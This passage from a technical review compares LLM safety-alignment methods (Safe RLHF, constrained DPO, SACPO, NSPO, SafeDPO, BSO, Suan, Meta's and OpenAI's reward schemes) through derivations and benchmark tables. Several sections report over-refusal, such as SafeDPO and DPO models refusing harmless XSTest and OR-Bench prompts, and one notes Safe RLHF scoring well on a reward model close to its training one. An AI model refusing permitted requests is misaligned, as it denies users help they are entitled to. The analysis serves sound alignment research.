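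Pandit and colleagues have better evidence that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words. One refusal called manipulating people for information "dangerous and unethical", and the cost model scored it as unsafe. Of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, the same cost model labelled only 94 safe. The new cost model labelled 786 safe, and human reviewers agreed with 714 of those labels. The prompts included many disguised requests, but the figure of 94 is still hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' test, in which a Safe RLHF cost model accepted 90.6% of a similar model's answers.

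People compared the trained models' answers to 1,172 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the new model beat Safe RLHF 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness. Because Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

### Constrained DPO

Safe RLHF is expensive. It needs a reward model and a cost model as well as reinforcement learning, and Dai and colleagues spent about $70,000 on labels and $120,000 on training equipment. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, keep the two scoring models but replace reinforcement learning with DPO:

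1. Choose a multiplier and score every answer in an existing dataset by $R - \lambda C$.
2. Relabel the preference pairs using these scores, so that the answer with the higher combined score usually becomes the preferred one.
3. Train the policy on the new pairs with DPO.
4. Measure the average cost of the policy's answers, adjust the multiplier and repeat.

The method was tested on Llama-2-7B with 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails. The last column of the table is estimated from the published averages and spreads, assuming that the spreads are standard deviations and that costs follow a normal distribution.

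| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Estimated share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 71% |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 | 75% |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 13% |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.90 | −9.47 | 22% |
| Constrained DPO, $\lambda = 0.4$ | 4.26 | −0.58 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues consider the version with a multiplier of 0.4 the best because it has the highest reward of the models that meet the limit of 0. But about half of its answers are probably unsafe, even though the method worked as the formula specifies. This makes it a clearer case against average limits than an invented example would be. The comparison with Beaver-v1 is also uneven, because Dai and colleagues trained that model from the weaker Alpaca-7B.

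### Solving for the multiplier first

Constrained DPO repeats the training each time the multiplier changes. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) avoids this by finding the right multiplier before training. Its method, CAN, uses the formula for the best policy under RLHF, with $R - \lambda C$ in place of the reward. The formula multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor proportional to $e^{(R - \lambda C)/\beta}$. A developer can therefore sample answers from the reference model, score them, and estimate the best policy's average cost for any multiplier.

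Suppose the forged prescription were the only prompt, the reference model gave each answer half the time, and $\beta$ were 1. The odds of instructions to refusal under the best policy would be $e^{6 - 3\lambda}$ to one. The instructions have a cost of 1 and the refusal has a cost of −2, so the average cost is 0 when the policy gives the instructions two-thirds of the time, at odds of two to one. Solving $e^{6-3\lambda} = 2$ gives a multiplier of 1.77, and one round of training with that weight produces a policy that meets the limit but still helps with forgery two-thirds of the time.

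If the sample from the reference model rarely includes an answer that the trained policy would give often, the estimate of the policy's average cost will be poor. CAN has two versions. MoCAN uses reward and safety models, and PeCAN works from preferences without them. The paper doesn't check whether PeCAN meets the safety limit, since there is no safety model to measure it with.

The method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model is writing its answer, without training the model.

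### One judgement after the other

Stepwise alignment, or SACPO, which Akifumi Wachi and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model with DPO on one judgement and then on the other. In theory the order makes no difference, because the formula for the best policy splits into factors:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(R - \lambda C)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}} \times e^{R/\beta} \times e^{-\lambda C/\beta}.$$

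Training on helpfulness multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the factor with $R$, and training on safety multiplies them by the factor with $C$. In the forgery example, with $\lambda = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, helpfulness training multiplies the odds of giving the instructions by about 403, and safety training divides them by about 8,103. If the odds start even, the policy gives the instructions about 5% of the time after both stages, in either order.

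This works only if the second step uses the model from the first step as its reference model and each step reaches its optimum. Real training usually stops earlier. If safety comes second and training stops too soon, the odds of getting the instructions remain too high. If helpfulness comes second, stopping early leaves the model too cautious, while training for too long can undo the safety training. Razin and colleagues found that DPO can also shift probability to answers outside the pairs, in which case the second step starts from a different model than the theory assumes.

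Peng and colleagues' results show that practice can depart far from the theory. SACPO made Alpaca-7B much safer but left Llama 3.2 3B with an average cost of +4.12, well above the limit. For Alpaca, the cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO, while GPT-4 rated SACPO safer. In Pandit and colleagues' human comparisons, SACPO nearly matched the fixed-penalty method on harmlessness, losing 48% to 52%, but lost 40% to 60% on helpfulness. These tests compare SACPO with other methods and don't isolate the effect of the order.

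### Protecting what the model can already do

Safety training can also damage unrelated abilities, such as mathematics. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) address this with NSPO, the method introduced in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*. NSPO makes safety the training objective rather than the constraint, and protects other abilities by restricting which changes to the policy's parameters are allowed.

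Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The researchers run 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematical and programming tasks through the model and record the inputs to each layer. If a change to the weights gives zero when multiplied by each of these inputs, the layer's output on them stays the same. Such changes form the *null space*. For example, if ordinary tasks used only the first of two input channels, safety training could freely change the weights on the second. At every training step, NSPO removes the part of the update that lies outside this space.

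The protection is approximate, because real inputs use every channel at least slightly and the researchers have to choose a cut-off. It also covers only the kinds of task in the sample. NSPO doesn't use helpfulness preferences, so it preserves the model's abilities without teaching it which answers people prefer.

Niu and colleagues compared NSPO with earlier constrained methods on two chat models that had already received safety training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on HarmBench (lower is better) and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems.

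| Training | Llama 3 8B, HarmBench | Llama 3 8B, MATH | Qwen 2.5 7B, HarmBench | Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 27.6% | 13.8% | 74.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 41.3% | 13.2% | 32.3% | 44.6% |
| MoCAN | 6.8% | 26.8% | 17.8% | 75.5% |
| PeCAN | 8.8% | 21.2% | 18.5% | 75.2% |
| NSPO | 0.2% | 27.1% | 0.5% | 75.1% |

NSPO made both models much safer with almost no loss in mathematical performance. It used verdicts from Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, so part of its advantage may come from a better safety signal. None of the benchmarks measures over-refusal, the most likely side effect of training for safety alone.

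Safe RLHF made Llama less safe on all seven safety benchmarks and Qwen less safe on five of them. The average limit may explain this, because a model that already refuses most harmful requests probably starts below it. The multiplier would then fall, and training would favour helpfulness over safety. Some of the damage may also come from the procedure's design for Alpaca, a weaker model. Safe RLHF mixes Alpaca's original training examples into its updates to preserve general ability, but those examples could make a stronger model worse.

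## Can safety labels rewrite the preference pairs?

Developers can use safety labels to correct the preference pairs before training, so that DPO trains the model to favour safe answers. SafeDPO, the simplest method of this kind, needs no reward model, cost model or reinforcement learning. A model trained this way gave no unsafe answers to the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it refused nearly four times as many harmless prompts as a Safe RLHF model. The method also depends heavily on accurate labels, because one wrong label can reverse a pair.

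### Keep, swap or drop

Kim and colleagues start with helpfulness preferences and a safety label for each answer. How SafeDPO handles a pair depends only on the pair's two safety labels.

| Kind of pair | What SafeDPO does | What the pair then teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | Keeps it | Prefer the more helpful answer |
| Mixed, safe answer preferred | Keeps it | Prefer the safe answer |
| Mixed, unsafe answer preferred | Swaps the two answers | Prefer the safe answer |
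| Both unsafe | Drops it | Nothing |

In the invented set of 100 pairs used earlier, SafeDPO would keep 55 pairs, swap 10 and drop 35. Of the 65 that remain, 25 train the model to choose a safe answer over an unsafe one. Deleting every pair with an unsafe winner would leave only 15 of these. The ten swapped pairs are especially useful because their safe answer is the less helpful one, so they train the model to give up some helpfulness for safety.

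The share of pairs the rule discards depends on the model that wrote the answers. The rule would drop 44% of the pairs from the first round of Safe RLHF, but only 6% of those from the third.

SafeDPO doesn't use harmlessness rankings, so a developer doesn't have to collect them. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* describes a similar baseline that does use them. The baseline orders two safe answers by helpfulness and other pairs by harmlessness, apparently including pairs of unsafe answers.

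### A reward of minus infinity

Safe RLHF began with a rule that every answer must be safe, then replaced it with a limit on average cost. Kim and colleagues return to the strict rule and build it into the reward:

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe,} \\ -\infty & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe.} \end{cases}$$

The best policy under RLHF then multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r_c(x,y)/\beta}$. This factor is zero for an unsafe answer, so the best policy never gives it. Safe answers keep their ordinary rewards, and the more helpful ones still gain probability. In an example from a conference poster by Kim and colleagues, a user is upset and might do something bad. An answer that declines to support harm but offers help with coping ranks first, a bare refusal second, and encouragement to act last, with a probability of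 zero.

Nobody can observe $r_c$ directly, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives the preferences it would produce:

1. If both answers are safe, their rewards haven't changed, so the original helpfulness preference still applies.
2. If only one answer is safe, its reward is infinitely higher, so it wins with a probability of 1. The safe answer should therefore be the winner, whichever one the rater chose.
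3. If both answers are unsafe, the best policy gives neither of them, so their order doesn't matter.

These are the same steps as keeping, swapping and dropping, so DPO on the rewritten pairs has the same optimum as the strict rule.

The proof assumes that the reference model gives safe answers at least some minimum share of the time, $\delta$, on every prompt. Otherwise, the strict rule could leave the policy with nothing to say. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption, since a model can always refuse. They also assume that rewards stay between some $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. They first subtract a finite penalty $C$ from the reward of every unsafe answer, and show that the best policy's unsafe answers have a total probability of at most $\epsilon$ if

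$$C \ge (r_{\max} - r_{\min}) + \beta \log\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} + \beta \log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}.$$

If rewards span 10 points, the reference model is safe at least 1% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1, a penalty of 11.2 is enough to keep unsafe answers below 0.1%. As the penalty grows, the best policy approaches the one that obeys the strict rule.

The argument also relies on correct labels, enough data, and training that reaches the optimum. Real datasets contain only a few answers to each prompt. If all the answers to a prompt are unsafe, SafeDPO drops every pair for that prompt, even though it may be one of the prompts the model handles worst. This would probably have happened often in the first round of Safe RLHF, where some prompts nearly always produced unsafe answers.

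### A finite penalty

*BSO* also subtracts a penalty $C$ from the reward of an unsafe answer, but works out what happens when the penalty stays finite. Let $s$ be 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, so that the reward becomes $r - Cs$. Dividing the best policy's probability for one answer by its probability for the other removes $Z(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = O_{\text{ref}} \times O_{\text{raters}}^{1/\beta} \times e^{-C(s_1 - s_2)/\beta}.$$

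Here $O_{\text{ref}}$ is the odds of the first answer over the second under the reference model, and $O_{\text{raters}}$ is the odds that raters prefer the first. The last factor corrects for safety and equals 1 when both answers have the same label.

Suppose the reference model gives a safe and an unsafe answer equally often, $\beta$ is 1, and raters prefer the unsafe answer 80% of the time. Without a penalty, the best policy gives the unsafe answer four times as often as the safe one. A penalty of 3 multiplies those odds by $e^{-3}$, or about 0.05, so the policy gives the safe answer about five times as often as the unsafe one.

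| Penalty | Odds of unsafe to safe | Share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1.386 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 1 to 5,507 | 0.02% |

The penalty has to be larger when raters prefer the unsafe answer more strongly. If they preferred it 99% of the time, a penalty of 4.6 would only make the odds even. A smaller $\beta$ increases the odds in favour of whichever answer is ahead, so with $\beta = 0.1$ a penalty of 3 in the original example would favour the safe answer by about ten million to one.

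Like the penalty in rectified policy optimisation, this one gives a safe answer no extra credit for being more cautious.

### Is the margin a heuristic?

SafeDPO adds one term to the DPO loss, a margin $\Delta$ that applies only to mixed pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)\big) - (s_l - s_w)\Delta\Big)\Big].$$

Here $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the winner and loser after any swap. Kim and colleagues used $\Delta = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$ in their main tests. With these values, the gradient weight on a mixed pair starts near 1, compared with 0.5 in ordinary DPO. The weight falls to 0.5 only once the odds of the safe answer over the unsafe one have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. Without the margin, it would be below 0.0001 by then.

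Kim and colleagues introduce the margin to suppress unsafe answers more strongly during training. They prove that it doesn't change the best policy, which already gives those answers zero probability. *BSO* calls the margin a heuristic because Kim and colleagues don't derive it from the training objective. *BSO* derives the same expression, with the penalty $C$ in place of $\Delta$, by fitting the policy's odds to the finite-penalty formula with a logistic loss.

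Both accounts are correct, but they apply to different data. *BSO*'s derivation uses the raters' original choices, without swapping any. In the example, 80% of those choices favour the unsafe answer, but with a margin of 3 the loss is lowest when the policy favours the safe answer by five to one. The best policy changes with the margin.

Once a developer has swapped the conflicting pairs, the safe answer wins every comparison with the unsafe one. The loss keeps falling as the unsafe answer's probability approaches zero, whatever the margin. As Kim and colleagues say, the margin affects only how strongly training pushes toward the safe answer. *BSO* also swaps and drops pairs in its experiments, because a very large penalty makes its loss numerically unstable. Its derivation therefore gives a possible source for the margin, but the margin doesn't determine the best policy for the data used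 in those experiments.

### SafeDPO's test results

Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with Safe RLHF and SACPO on the same two tests they used for their DPO runs, and added GPT-4 as a second judge of safety on PKU-SafeRLHF. The helpfulness scale again runs from 0 for the reference model to 10 for the model trained with DPO on helpfulness preferences.

| Measure | SafeDPO | Safe RLHF | SACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
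| Harmless ratio on PKU-SafeRLHF, cost model | 96.9% | 89.0% | 89.6% |
| Harmless ratio on PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT-4 | 100% | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF, reward model | 4.6 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Harmless ratio on XSTest's unsafe prompts | 100% | 84.5% | 86.0% |
| Over-refusal on XSTest's safe prompts | 12.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

On XSTest, Safe RLHF gave unsafe answers to 31 of the 200 unsafe prompts, while SafeDPO gave none. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with 8 for Safe RLHF. With only 200 unsafe prompts tested, SafeDPO's true rate of unsafe answers to such prompts could still be as high as about 1.5%.

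The over-refusal that Kim and colleagues attribute to the strict safety rule more likely comes from the training data. Under the rule, a full answer to a harmless question is safe, so it keeps its reward and should rank above a refusal. But most PKU-SafeRLHF prompts ask for something harmful, so training repeatedly favours refusing over complying, and the margin strengthens this effect. The model may also see too few harmless questions with alarming words to learn to distinguish them from harmful ones.

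Most of SafeDPO's safety improvement seems to come from the swaps. Even without the margin, its harmless ratio was comparable to Safe RLHF's, and a margin of 50 made the model less helpful. Results were similar for five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, whose harmless ratios ranged from 95.5% to 97.9%.

SafeDPO also trained much faster, taking 23 minutes, while Safe RLHF took nearly ten hours, including the time to train its reward and cost models. During policy training, SafeDPO uses two networks and Safe RLHF uses six.

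The comparison may favour SafeDPO somewhat. Kim and colleagues reduced the batch size for Safe RLHF to avoid running out of memory, and they used SACPO's published models instead of training their own from their reference model. But when they reran SafeDPO and Safe RLHF with three random seeds, SafeDPO kept its lead and its results varied less than Safe RLHF's.

### Helpfulness according to people and AI judges

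Human and AI judges ranked the models' helpfulness differently. The five annotators recruited by Kim and colleagues rated the reference model by far the most helpful, and SafeDPO and Safe RLHF almost equally. GPT-4 and the reward model ranked the reference model last of the three.

| Model | Safe, according to people | Helpful, according to people | Helpfulness out of 10, GPT-4 | Helpfulness, reward model |
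|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 43.0% | 86.8% | 4.3 | 0 |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% | 8.1 | 4.6 |

The annotators set safety aside, but GPT-4's instructions listed qualities such as accuracy, completeness and professionalism without telling it to ignore harm. One test question asked how to insult a "frenemy" without being noticed. GPT-4 scored an answer that suggested insults at between 2 and 7 out of 10 for helpfulness, depending on which of three sets of instructions it had. It scored an answer that advised against insults at 8 under all three. The reward model differs from the annotators because it learned from a dataset in which raters often counted a kind redirection as helpful.

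Either definition of helpfulness can be reasonable, but an AI judge can count the same improvement twice. If a model stops giving harmful answers, its safety score rises, and its helpfulness score may rise for the same reason.

Kim and colleagues tried to separate helpfulness from safety by comparing answers only when both were safe. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, SafeDPO beat the DPO model trained on helpfulness preferences in 84.5% of all comparisons, but in only 62.1% when both answers were safe. Against Safe RLHF, its win rate fell from 65.9% to 59.7%. Much of SafeDPO's apparent helpfulness advantage over the DPO model therefore came from safety. The restricted comparison is fairer, but it leaves out every prompt on which the other model gave an unsafe answer. It is also weak evidence about everyday requests, because the prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF.

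A reward model can also mislead when it closely resembles the one used in training. When Kim and colleagues scored the models for helpfulness with an older reward model, nearly identical to the one used to train Safe RLHF, Safe RLHF got 10 and SafeDPO got 1.3. Safe RLHF had learned to score well on that particular reward model, and its advantage disappeared with a newer one, where it got 4.2 and SafeDPO got 4.6.

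### Does a stronger penalty make a model safer?

*BSO* argues that DPO's logistic loss gives too little weight to the mixed pairs that a model gets badly wrong, because it caps the weight of each pair. The paper derives a family of losses with the same best policy and tests one in which the weight can keep growing, at a rate controlled by $\lambda$.

The tests used two small models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. On both, *BSO* scored as safer and more helpful than SafeDPO, SACPO and Safe RLHF under the same reward and cost models that Kim and colleagues used. DeepSeek-V4's ratings gave the same result for Llama, but its instructions for judging helpfulness were nearly identical to those Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4, so its helpfulness scores may also partly reflect safety. It isn't clear that the advantage would carry over to larger models.

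*BSO* also varied the penalty from 5 to 50 on the smaller model. Low penalties kept the model helpful but made it only slightly safer. A penalty of 30 gave the best balance, with a slightly higher harmless ratio than SafeDPO. At 40 and above, both helpfulness and the harmless ratio fell. In the finite-penalty formula, a larger penalty can only make unsafe answers rarer, so the decline in the harmless ratio must come from the training process.

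The published formula for the weights suggests one explanation. With a penalty of 30 and $\lambda = 0.2$, the best settings in the paper, a mixed pair starts training with a weight of about $10^{15}$, while a pair of safe answers has a weight of 0.5. *BSO* caps the size of each training step, which should keep the model from breaking down, but a single mixed pair could still far outweigh the other 15 pairs in a batch. Unless the code differs from the formula, the model would learn little from pairs of safe answers early in training, although *BSO* says these pairs help keep it useful. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.6 or more made both safety and helpfulness collapse.

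### When a label is wrong

Because SafeDPO rewrites pairs according to their labels, a single wrong label can change what a pair teaches.

| True pair | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | Preferred answer labelled unsafe | The less helpful answer wins, with a margin |
| Both safe | Dispreferred answer labelled unsafe | The right answer wins, with an unnecessary margin |
| Mixed | Safe answer labelled unsafe | SafeDPO drops the pair |
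| Mixed, safe answer preferred | Unsafe answer labelled safe | The right answer wins, without a margin |
| Mixed, unsafe answer preferred | Unsafe answer labelled safe | The unsafe answer wins, without a margin |
| Both unsafe | Either answer labelled safe | The mislabelled answer wins, with a margin |

Mistakes in pairs of unsafe answers are particularly harmful. If one label in ten were wrong, about 6 of the 35 such pairs in the invented set would enter training as mixed pairs, each with an unsafe answer as the winner. With 3% of labels wrong, about 2 would. Ordinary DPO would have trained on all 35, but it has no margin to keep the push towards the harmful answer at nearly full strength.

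The labeller's strictness matters even when it makes no mistakes. GPT-4o-mini classified 82% of the safer answers in a large PKU-SafeRLHF sample as unsafe. With labels that strict, SafeDPO would probably drop most of the dataset. *BSO* acknowledges that its method also inherits any errors or bias in the labels.

*CompassDPO* (2026) is meant to reduce the effect of unreliable pairs during training. It uses the difference inside the DPO loss to measure how far the policy has moved towards a pair's winner and away from its loser, and weakens updates that seem unreliable. In tests on PKU-SafeRLHF with four base models, the gains were largest when some of the labels had been flipped. *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead removes the hardest and most ambiguous pairs, and reports better results than DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF.

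Both methods could mishandle conflicting pairs. After a swap, the winner is the answer that raters found less helpful, and a model that tends to comply may assign it a low probability. The pair could then look like a labelling error even though its labels are correct. If the method gives the pair less weight or removes it, the model loses an example of when to put safety first.

### Which harm is worse?

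A yes-or-no safety label doesn't distinguish minor from severe harm, so SafeDPO gives both a reward of minus infinity. A bare refusal therefore always ranks above a useful answer with a minor safety problem.

A finite penalty could vary with the severity of the harm. In the earlier example, where raters prefer the unsafe answer by four to one, a developer might set penalties of 1, 3 and 10 for minor, moderate and severe harm. The best policy would favour the unsafe answer by about 1.5 to one if the harm were minor, but would favour the safe answer by five to one if it were moderate and by 5,507 to one if it were severe. The developer would be deliberately allowing some minor harm, and could no longer swap every conflicting pair. *BSO* suggests richer safety labels as future work but tests only yes-or-no labels.

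SafeDPO also drops the pairs that could teach a model which of two harmful answers is worse. This matters only if the trained model still gives unsafe answers, and according to the cost model, it did so on 25 of 798 test questions.

One comparison suggests that keeping these pairs doesn't necessarily make unsafe answers rarer. The DPO run on harmlessness rankings keeps them and orders them by harm. In the same set of experiments, with a margin of 10 for both methods, this run had a harmless ratio of 93.9% and a helpfulness score of 3.4, compared with 97.2% and 4.9 for SafeDPO. But the two runs also ranked pairs of safe answers differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping pairs. The harmless ratio also doesn't measure whether the remaining unsafe answers were milder.

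Another reason to drop pairs of two compliant answers is that training on them with DPO could make a model refuse less often. Razin and colleagues found this effect and attributed it to likelihood displacement. SafeDPO drops these pairs but keeps pairs of two refusals, which had the same effect in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

### A margin for each kind of harm

A model can have a high overall harmless ratio despite a serious weakness. Suppose 5% of prompts concern one kind of harm, and the model answers them safely only 60% of the time. If it answers the other prompts safely 99% of the time, its overall harmless ratio is 97%.

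*Cat-DPO* (Yang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) gives each category of harm its own margin, which grows while the model gives unsafe answers in that category and shrinks once the model improves. In tests on two base models against six other training methods, Yang and colleagues report better overall helpfulness and harmlessness, and a smaller gap between the safest and least safe categories.

The method needs category labels as well as safety labels, and a reliable estimate of how safe the model is in each category. That estimate could be difficult to get for rare categories such as child abuse, or when one answer belongs to several categories. A larger margin also can't recover differences in severity within a category, since minor and severe harm would still get the same margin.

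### Reducing over-refusal

SafeDPO's over-refusal also appeared in a later study with newer models. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters to compare SafeDPO with DPO and their own method, Suan. The table gives averages over the eight models, calculated from their results. OR-Bench, like the safe half of XSTest, measures refusals of harmless requests. For AlpacaEval, which uses ordinary prompts, a judge model scored answers from 1 to 5.

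| Training | HarmBench attack success | XSTest over-refusal | OR-Bench over-refusal | AlpacaEval quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

Cherednichenko and Klypa used the safety labels to build their preference pairs, apparently with the safe answer as the preferred one. Their DPO models were therefore not trained on helpfulness preferences alone.

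Suan changes the loss in two ways. Ordinary DPO starts with a half-strength push on every pair, even if the model already strongly favours the preferred answer. Suan bases the push on the policy's own odds. If the preferred answer is already 99 times as likely as the other, the push starts at about 0.004, so training changes little where the model already does well. A second term pulls both answers' probabilities back towards the reference model's. In a test on Gemma 2, DPO and SafeDPO made the preferred answers much less likely, while Suan largely prevented this.

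Suan's first change could also make it miss some dangerous cases. Every extra token lowers an answer's probability, so a short refusal can be far more likely than one particular set of long instructions, even if the model usually complies in some wording. Under the published loss, training on that pair would barely change the model. DPO avoids this at the start of training because it compares each answer's probability with the reference model's. Suan's weak training on such pairs may help explain why it refuses fewer harmless requests and blocks fewer attacks.

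Cherednichenko and Klypa describe Suan's safety as superior, but attacks succeeded more often with Suan than with SafeDPO on all eight models and all four safety tests. They point out that a badly damaged model can look safe because its answers are too poor to help an attacker. This may apply to Gemma 2, whose AlpacaEval score was 2.1 after SafeDPO training and whose accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 64% to 33%. The explanation is less convincing for Qwen 3, which kept a quality score of 4.0 and nearly all of its MMLU accuracy. SafeDPO cut attack success on Qwen 3 to 7.6% on HarmBench, versus 10.6% with Suan, although the model's answers to harder prompts became much worse.

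The size of SafeDPO's side effects probably depends on how the developer trains the model. Cherednichenko and Klypa trained small sets of added parameters for one pass through the data, with a learning rate 200 times as high as the one Kim and colleagues used for three passes. Added parameters usually need a higher rate, so the number alone doesn't show that the training was too aggressive. But Cherednichenko and Klypa's DPO models refused 25% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while the DPO model that Kim and colleagues trained on harmlessness rankings refused 4%. Both DPO runs favoured safe answers, so such a large difference suggests that the training setup or the choice of pairs caused some of the over-refusal in the SafeDPO models too.

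## How do developers combine them in released models?

Developers used to let either helpfulness or safety decide an answer's reward, but now they reward answers that do well on both. For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, and reviewers found the model safer and more helpful than the earlier o3. Developers disclose much less about how they use human preferences to train their newest models.

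### One score or the other in Llama 2

Meta trained two reward models for *Llama 2* in 2023, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because it expected a single model to have difficulty when the two goals conflict. The two models agreed more than that expectation suggests. On pairs from the safety data in which raters found one answer significantly better, the safety model scored that answer higher 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model did so 89.9% of the time. On similar pairs from the helpfulness data, the figures were 64.6% for the safety model and 80.7% for the helpfulness model.

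Meta's helpfulness model probably did better on safety than Anthropic's because it was trained partly on safety comparisons and because Meta's safety data contained no conflicting pairs.

During reinforcement learning, a rule decided which of the two scores to use:

$$R_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a risky prompt or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15, \\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

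$R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. Meta had tagged the prompts that seemed likely to lead to unsafe answers. The table shows the rule applied to two prompts with invented scores. Meta also rescaled the result and subtracted the usual KL penalty, which the table omits.

| Request | Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
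| How to shoplift (tagged) | Instructions | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| How to shoplift (tagged) | Refusal | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| How to kill a computer process (untagged) | Full answer | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| How to kill a computer process (untagged) | Refusal | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The right answer gets the higher score in both cases. A fixed weighted sum can score the wrong answer higher on such a mixture, but under Meta's rule the refusal's slightly higher safety score doesn't count on an untagged prompt.

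But the rule depends on accurate tags. If the word "kill" had led Meta to tag the computer question, the refusal would have won, 0.98 to 0.80. Helpfulness doesn't directly affect how answers to tagged prompts are ranked, so a refusal with good advice beats one without advice only if the safety model scores it higher. Helpfulness comparisons made up 10% of the safety model's training data, and Meta found them especially useful for ranking two safe answers.

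The 0.15 threshold is meant to catch unsafe answers to untagged prompts. On Meta's safety test data, 89% of the answers that scored below it were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low. If an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt had a safety score of 0.16, it would still receive its full helpfulness score.

### Adding written rules to the helpfulness reward

A year later, *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) described an OpenAI method that replaces most human safety rankings with written rules. The researchers had found that annotators without precise instructions fall back on their own habits. When ranking answers about self-harm, for example, some favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Correcting such a habit can require new rankings, whereas a developer using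 written rules can edit the relevant rule.

The method starts with a reward model trained on helpfulness preferences, from data without any unsafe requests. It then adds the rules in three steps:

1. Researchers write a policy that matches each kind of request to a response. The model should comply, refuse briefly or, in cases such as self-harm, decline with empathy.
2. They break the policy into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as whether it apologises, refuses or criticises the user. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true.
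3. They add a weighted sum of these estimates to the helpfulness reward.

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = R(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the estimate for statement $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers of different quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. They then fitted the weights so that, as far as possible, each better answer's total score was at least one point higher than each worse one's. Suppose the reward model gives 3 points to instructions for a robbery and 0 to a polite refusal. The rules must then shift the difference by at least 4 points in favour of the refusal. If the reward model scored the instructions even higher, the fitted weights would have to be larger.

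People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the prompts for the grading model. The largest grading model judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, and the smallest 44%.

Mu and colleagues compared three models about the size of GPT-4. The table's first two columns of figures come from a blind check by members of the research team. For the last column, an automated judge assessed responses to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

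| Training | Unsafe answers, human check | Over-refusal, human check | Unsafe answers, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness preferences only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 30.7% |
| With human safety rankings | 0% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| With written rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.0% |

The researchers favour the written rules because they give the best balance, with a combined score of 97.1, against 91.7 for human safety rankings. But this score counts refusing a harmless request as just as bad as answering a harmful one. A developer who cares more about preventing harm could reasonably choose the human rankings, which led to about a twentieth as many unsafe answers on WildChat.

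The human rankings may also have had a correctable flaw. After the first training run on these rankings, the model refused every harmless prompt in the test, because the data had too few examples in which refusing a harmless request was ranked low. The researchers added a step to fix the data, but some of the remaining over-refusal could have the same cause.

Helpfulness preferences still affected the model's responses to sensitive prompts. When Mu and colleagues removed the helpfulness reward for those prompts and used only the rules, the model refused slightly more harmless requests.

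### Why OpenAI began to judge the answer

Both methods depend on sorting requests into those a model should answer and those it should refuse, which can easily go wrong. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the request that read like an engineering exercise but refused the one worded a little more suspiciously, even though the information would have been equally dangerous in either case.

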